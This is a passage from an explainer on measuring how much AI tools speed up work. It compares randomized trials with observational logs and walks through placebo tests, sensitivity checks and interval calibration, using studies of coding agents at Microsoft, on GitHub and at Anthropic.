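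An observational comparison of firms may come closer to the effect of a full rollout than a trial that randomizes individuals. Chen and Stratton's estimates include the delays in review, which a comparison of colleagues would mostly miss. But nobody randomized when the firms adopted the tools.

### Slow outcomes and unusual volunteers

Some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts, as with the social scientists whose papers take more than six months to write. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations during the break and by 0.16 two weeks after it ended. At the later survey they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. Only about 70 percent of participants answered that survey, so the later findings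 are less secure. If they are right, a trial that stopped on the last day of the break would have missed them.

People also need time to learn a tool. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but much more after six months of practice. Some researchers interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had seen the opposite problem, in which participants relied too much on AI and forgot they could also search the internet.

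Volunteers can also differ in other ways from the people a decision concerns. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met their conditions, which included using Chrome and being willing to give up AI for pay. In the Active Site trial, 81 percent of participants were undergraduates. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts studied legal work with law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

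Researchers can reweight a trial to match another population, but only on traits they have recorded. Developers declined to join METR's trial partly because of how much they expected AI to help, which the usual background questions would not measure. METR could ask people who decline how much they expect AI to help, but it still would not know whether they were right.

The trial's task, like its volunteers, may be unrepresentative. In misuse studies, researchers have to choose one of many routes to an attack, and one expert warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

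### Models that change or disappear

The AI can change during a trial. An expert planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the older version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in the study, the trial still gives a sound estimate, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the two groups use different tools.

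The model tested in a trial may be replaced before anyone reads the results. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a trial can take two years or more from planning to final results. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. To repeat such a study with a newer model, researchers have to recruit new people, which an automated test doesn't require.

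What people can do without the tool also changes. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a task using only the internet and 15 percent do so with a chatbot, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Two years later, search engines have better AI built in, so 20 percent succeed with the internet alone and 25 percent with the newest chatbot. The uplift has halved to 5 points, but the share of novices who can do the task with a chatbot has risen by two-thirds, and both changes matter to someone worried about misuse.

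Paskov and colleagues describe calls for AI companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers. In a post for METR, one of the Active Site trial's researchers points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The researcher also raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models come out.

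An out-of-date trial can still be a good benchmark for observational data from the same months. If an analyst's method recovers the result of an early-2025 trial from early-2025 logs, that is some reason to trust the method on newer logs. It becomes a weaker reason as the mix of people who use AI changes, because the selection bias may change too.

### METR's alternatives

METR lists six other ways to study developers' productivity. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. These would cost more per hour and reveal less about slow effects. Another is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. If developers held back the tasks they wanted AI for, they would then do so in both groups, but METR expects even more developers to refuse, and the estimate would be less precise.

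Researchers can also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose what to submit. However, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot of this approach in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

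The pilot avoids the refusals that spoiled the late-2025 trial, but 1.8 is the gain from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. To find the uplift from Fable 5 compared with no AI, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up on this task, which would require somebody to do the task without AI.

The other three alternatives are observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone. They don't require people to give up AI, but they also don't randomize who uses it. Questionnaires again have the problem that people must imagine working without AI, and tests of agents don't include a human user.

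Better access to a company's records may not settle how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about this speedup. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

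### When the trial and the log disagree

In the example of withheld tasks, AI saves 10 percent on submitted work, 50 percent on withheld work and 26 percent overall. Suppose an analyst also has a log of everything these developers did outside the trial, and the adjusted estimate from the log is a saving of 35 percent. The trial's estimate is 16 points below the true average, and the log's is 9 points above it. So a trial that leaves out much of the relevant work can give a less accurate estimate than a biased log.

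The analyst could learn more by dividing the log into the kinds of task that developers submitted and the kinds they withheld, if METR asks them to list both. Suppose the log gives savings of 19 percent for the submitted kinds and 59 percent for the withheld kinds. The trial found 10 percent for the submitted kinds, so the log is 9 points too high there. If it is also 9 points too high for the withheld kinds, the corrected estimates are 10 and 50 percent, and the average across tasks is 26 percent. The analyst can't confirm from the data that the error is the same for both, but can report how the answer changes if it isn't.

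The main reason not to discard a flawed trial is that, for the tasks that entered it, random assignment made those done with AI comparable to those done without it, even on characteristics nobody recorded. Logs lack this comparability, however large they are, because developers decide when to use AI.

A trial is a weaker benchmark if developers abandon many of the tasks they are assigned to do without AI, or if many controls secretly use it, because its results then need corrections that also rest on assumptions. Developers in METR's trial abandoned some of their no-AI tasks, but the larger problem was that they kept other tasks out of the randomization. The results are therefore better evidence about the tasks developers were willing to do without AI than about the ones they withheld. Before trusting a much larger estimate from a log for the withheld tasks, an analyst should check how far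 the log's estimate is from the trial's on the tasks both cover.

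## How can an estimate be judged when no trial exists?

An analyst who has no trial to compare an estimate with can still look for the kinds of error that trials have exposed in other studies. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the trial that would answer the question, and note where the study departs from it.
2. Find out what led people to adopt the tool.
3. Check for a pretest, a comparison group from the same setting, and overlap.
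4. Run the same analysis where the true effect should be zero.
5. Work out how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the decision.
6. Widen the confidence interval to allow for the errors that similar studies have made.

Three 2026 studies of coding tools are good test cases. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied agents that carry out coding tasks from typed instructions. They estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted these agents merged 24 percent more pull requests. Chen and Stratton compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by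 only 30 percent.

### The trial nobody ran

Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026 with engineers who never used either. The corresponding trial would have taken engineers who had never used these agents, given a random half of them access on January 5, and counted everyone's merged pull requests until the end of April.

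Some of those adopters had probably started earlier, since Microsoft began giving out Claude Code in late 2025. Their earlier output would then already include some of the benefit, which would make the estimate too low.

The comparison group could make the estimate too high, because who belongs to it depends on what people did later. Suppose half of all engineers have a busy spring and merge 20 percent more pull requests, with or without an agent. Suppose also that the busy engineers who lack an agent start using one in February. The engineers who never use one then all have a quiet spring. Half of the January adopters are busy, so their merged pull requests rise by 10 percent relative to the comparison group's, even if the agents have no effect.

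Writing down the trial also clarifies what the 24 percent means. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is the effect of adding a command-line agent, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. It applies to engineers who took up an agent almost immediately and may not apply to those who held back.

Chen and Stratton estimated that a firm's adoption of agents raised pull requests by 23 percent across all its engineers, including those who never used the agent. The estimate is similar to Microsoft's figure but doesn't directly confirm it, because the effect on users alone could be larger. If 60 percent of engineers used the agent and the rest were unaffected, the effect on users would be 23 ÷ 0.6, or about 38 percent.

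### Why people adopted, and whom to compare them with

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of whether an engineer started using Copilot CLI was use by coworkers. Engineers had 216 percent higher odds of trying it in a given week if more than a quarter of the people who shared their manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. The odds were 82 percent higher if their own manager had used it. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds than those who had created none.

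The link with past output is the easier problem because the study has 461 days of pretest data. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used these data to find a combination of non-users whose daily output tracked the adopters', then projected that combination's output forward from January 5. They also improved overlap by restricting the sample to engineers who had recently merged pull requests and dropping the extremes.

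The clustering by team is harder to correct for. If a team adopted agents just as it began preparing a product launch, its output would have jumped anyway, while the output of non-users elsewhere in Microsoft would not. Non-users under the same senior manager would be a better comparison group, although their colleagues' agents might affect their work too.

Chen and Stratton give a more convincing reason why some firms adopted before others. Firms usually gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot before buying such a tool, and these steps take much longer in some firms than in others. A slow legal department probably has little to do with how fast engineers' output would have grown without the tool. But a firm also chooses when to start looking, and one with a big release ahead may start sooner and rush the approval. An analyst who knew when each firm started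 looking and when it got approval could compare firms that started in the same month but waited different lengths of time.

Developers on GitHub choose when to start using an AI tool, often at the start of a burst of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had created a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids controls who secretly use AI, but it also means that anything else that changed over the year is counted as an effect of the tool.

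Such changes can be large. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

### Tests where the true effect is zero

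Placebo tests use a negative control, which is an outcome the treatment cannot affect or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. The control is useful when it would show the same bias as the main analysis. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a flu vaccination study that also looked at hospital admissions for injury. A flu shot doesn't prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with.

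Suppose a firm finds that engineers who adopt a coding agent merge 24 percent more pull requests and attend 6 percent more customer meetings than expected. The agent has no effect on meetings, but a busy project increases both. Meetings are therefore a negative control, and their increase shows that the pull request estimate is biased. Correcting the estimate requires an assumption about how much a busy project raises each outcome. If it raises both by the same percentage, the agent's effect is 1.24 ÷ 1.06 = 1.17, a 17 percent increase. If it raises pull requests by twice as much as meetings, the effect is 1.24 ÷ 1.12 = 1.11, an 11 percent increase. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to set the threshold for evidence of bias in advance.

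Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the Microsoft analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025. The estimated effect of this fake rollout was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.6 percent. This is reassuring about the months before the real rollout, but the interval still includes a false effect more than a third as large as the main estimate. The test also cannot detect anything that changed for the adopters in January.

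Demirer and colleagues applied their method to developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software so it runs the same way on different computers. The table compares Docker with "sync agents", which work alongside a developer in real time. It covers weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, and the intervals are calculated as if the two estimates were independent. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.

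| | Sync agents | Docker | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 183% | 559 (487 to 630) |
| Commits | 109% | 23% | 86 (77 to 95) |
| Pull requests | 65% | 22% | 43 (35 to 52) |
| Releases | 20% | 12% | 8 (−3 to 18) |

Docker may really make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat its figures as an upper bound on this kind of bias. Even at that bound, most of the effect on commits remains. The effect on releases is much less certain, because the increase in releases that followed Docker adoption was more than half as large.

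The result also varies by tool. Demirer and colleagues identified Claude Code and Docker users in almost the same way, by a configuration file in their projects. Releases rose 29 percent after people adopted Claude Code, 17 percentage points more than after they adopted Docker (interval 2 to 32). For OpenAI's Codex, the estimate was 0.2 percent.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) explains a check that readers can do without the data. The reader takes the end of the confidence interval closest to zero and asks whether something unmeasured could have produced a difference that large. The Microsoft interval runs from 14.5 to 33.7 percent, so the statistical evidence of any benefit would disappear only if adopters had merged at least 14.5 percent more pull requests for reasons other than the agents.

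A company usually needs to know more than whether the effect is above zero. Suppose the agents pay for themselves only if they raise output by at least 10 percent. Correcting for a bias of 14 points would bring the estimate down to 10 percent, and correcting for a bias of 4.5 points would bring the lower limit down to 10 percent. Checking only against zero can miss a large error. The estimate for the Windows feature easily passed that check but was wrong by 11 points.

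To judge whether 4.5 points is plausible, the analyst can suggest a specific cause and calculate:

bias ≈ (share of adopters affected − share of non-adopters affected) × effect of the cause

If 30 percent of adopters and 10 percent of non-adopters were preparing product launches, and a launch raises pull requests by 40 percent, the bias is about 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Removing it lowers the estimate to 16 percent, which still justifies the cost, but the lower limit falls to 6.5 percent. Microsoft could use its launch calendar to check how many people in each group were preparing launches.

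The size of an estimate can be a reason to trust it, as it was for smoking. Zhang and Small describe a study in which heavy smokers died of lung cancer at nine times the rate of similar non-smokers, with an interval from 5 to 18. The statistician R.A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Researchers later found gene variants linked to both, but the variants raised the odds of lung cancer by a factor of only 1.7, which is too small to explain a ninefold difference.

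The same reasoning failed for vitamin C. In 1976, Cameron and Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients given large doses lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 similar patients, with an interval from 100 to 220 days. Randomized trials found no effect. Cameron and Pauling had not adjusted for how advanced the disease was, and later evidence suggested that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. That difference could have produced a gap of 100 days or more, even though a hidden cause that large sounds unlikely.

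Judging an estimate means weighing the size of the effect against what the researchers measured and how people came to receive the treatment. The 741 percent rise in lines of code is large, but lines also rose by 183 percent among people who had only adopted Docker.

### Widening the interval by past errors

An ordinary confidence interval allows for chance but assumes that the method has no bias. Empirical calibration adds an allowance for bias, based on how far similar analyses have missed known answers. The known answers can come from randomized benchmarks or from negative controls, where the answer is zero. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped:

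calibrated estimate = estimate − average past error

calibrated standard error = √(sampling error² + spread of past errors²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the past errors after removing the part due to chance.

Medical researchers routinely judge estimates without a trial. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* tested its method in three databases on negative controls, where the true risk ratio is 1. The estimated ratios averaged between 1.18 and 1.31, so a ratio of 1.3 for the antibiotics would have been weak evidence of harm. The method in *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* did much better. Between 91 and 96 percent of its confidence intervals for negative controls included 1, close to the expected 95 percent, and calibrating the estimates changed them little.

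Suppose the Microsoft estimate of 24 percent has a sampling standard error of 2 points, and the errors in similar studies have averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The calibrated standard error is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 44 percent. Without calibration, it would run from 20 to 28 percent.

Both inputs are illustrative. Nobody has compiled a record of past errors for AI tools, and the interval that Murphy-Hill and colleagues published implies a sampling error of about 4.9 points. Using 4.9 instead of 2 barely changes the interval, which becomes about 2 to 46 percent, because past errors account for most of its width. With the sampling error of 2, if past estimates had also been 5 points too high on average, the calibrated estimate would be 19 percent and the interval would include zero.

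The three Copilot trials are too imprecise to supply the missing record of how observational estimates compare with randomized ones. Their gaps between the two ranged from −35 to 52 points, but much of this could be chance.

Calibration also assumes that the new study resembles the old ones. A method that is accurate when the true effect is zero may still be inaccurate when the effect is large, so researchers also calibrate intervals with positive controls, which are cases with a known, nonzero effect.

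### The choice of outcome

For sync agents, the choice of outcome changes the estimate more than the correction for bias does. Correcting for bias by subtracting the whole Docker effect reduces the estimated rise in commits from 109 to 86 percent. Measuring releases instead of commits reduces the estimate to 20 percent.

| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Finished output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
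| Demirer and colleagues, sync agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | 30% | 20% | 23% | No significant rise in issues resolved |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, command-line agents | Not reported | Not reported | 24% | Not reported |

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the decline from left to right to human bottlenecks. An agent can write code in minutes, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Chen and Stratton's results fit this explanation. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues, which are pieces of work that have reached the live product. They also checked whether issues had become bigger and found no change in how long a typical issue should take an engineer.

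Some of the decline in Demirer and colleagues' figures may have other causes. Docker adopters show a similar pattern, with 183 percent more lines but only 12 percent more releases. The analysis of releases also includes only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Judging from the sample sizes, that is about 12 percent of the cases in the analysis of commits.

The size of an estimate also depends on how it is averaged. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55 percent, but total commits rise by only 11 percent. In their data, sync agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. However, the effects shrank between commits and releases at every level of activity,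 so differences between developers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Comparing estimates for different outcomes can make a study look validated. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete increases commits by 36 percent, and they consider this consistent with the Copilot trials. But the 26 percent increase in the trials was in pull requests, and their own estimate for pull requests is 11 percent. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so the comparison is too imprecise to show either agreement or disagreement.

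More app releases may not mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not increase. The App Store has no comparison group, and customers may need longer than three months to find new apps.

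A manager deciding how many code reviewers to hire needs to know the effect on pull requests. An investor asking whether AI will produce more software that people use should give much more weight to the right-hand column.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nobody at the company went without AI, so this is a before-and-after comparison. But output per engineer had been flat for four years, and it began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code. No other obvious cause seems large enough to explain most of the rise, so the dispute is about how much the extra code is worth.

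In a 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to infer "researcher uplift", meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to achieve as much as they do with it, from the eightfold rise in code. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times as much code gives √8 (about 2.8) times as much research.

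Kwa varied how easily code can replace other kinds of work, and the estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

The result is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa held at half for simplicity. If that share was a third, the simplest model gives the cube root of 8, which is 2.

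The new code may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central figure but calls it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2.1. If half of that code were also nearly worthless, the uplift would be about 1.5.

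Kwa replies that output rose from 2.5 times its old level to 8 times when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordier code probably can't explain most of that rise. The models also assume that researchers spend their time where it advances research most, and METR's 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt this.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. This can be true even if Kwa is right, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes progress 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much of its new code is redundant and how its researchers divided their time before and after they got agents.

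### Making benchmarks cheaply

Companies already log the outcomes, so they could create randomized benchmarks at little extra cost, for example by drawing lots for the order in which staff get a new tool. Suppose 2,000 engineers get an agent three months before another 2,000. If the standard deviation of output between engineers, after adjusting for past output, is 60 percent of the average, the standard error of the estimated effect is 60 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or 1.9 percentage points. If whole teams of ten are assigned together, and differences between teams account for a fifth of the variance, the standard error rises to 3.2 points.

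Where everyone already has access, a company can randomize encouragement, for example by inviting a random half of its engineers to try an agent they have not used. Nobody has to give up AI, which avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, but the estimate is less precise. If the invitation raises use from 40 to 60 percent, the effect on engineers who use the agent only because they were invited is the difference between the two groups divided by 0.2. That division raises the standard error from 1.9 to 9.5 points, and getting it back to 1.9 would take 25 times as many people. The invitation should be brief, because a full training course could improve the work of people who already use the agent.

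A company can also run a small trial inside a population whose behavior it already logs, as Microsoft did with the Windows feature. Young and Dillon note that Microsoft included only devices whose users had not already turned the feature on. The trial so could not measure the effect on people who had chosen it. A company could avoid this by asking everyone in a small group whether they would choose the tool, then randomizing the group before the tool becomes available. The trial's effect on those who say yes is a much closer benchmark for an observational estimate of the effect on adopters.

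Suppose the benchmark is 15 percent and the observational estimate from the same company's logs is 24 percent, an error of 9 percentage points. If 20 companies published such errors with their standard errors, analysts would have the start of the record that empirical calibration needs.

Many firms already run small pilots before adopting a tool, a step Chen and Stratton list as usual, and they could choose the participants at random instead of taking volunteers. With 25 people in each group and the same variation in output, one pilot's estimate would have a standard error of 17 points, too large to be very useful alone. Pooling 200 such pilots would reduce it to about 1.2 points. Chen and Stratton's data come from an analytics company that already records the same kinds of outcome at hundreds of firms.
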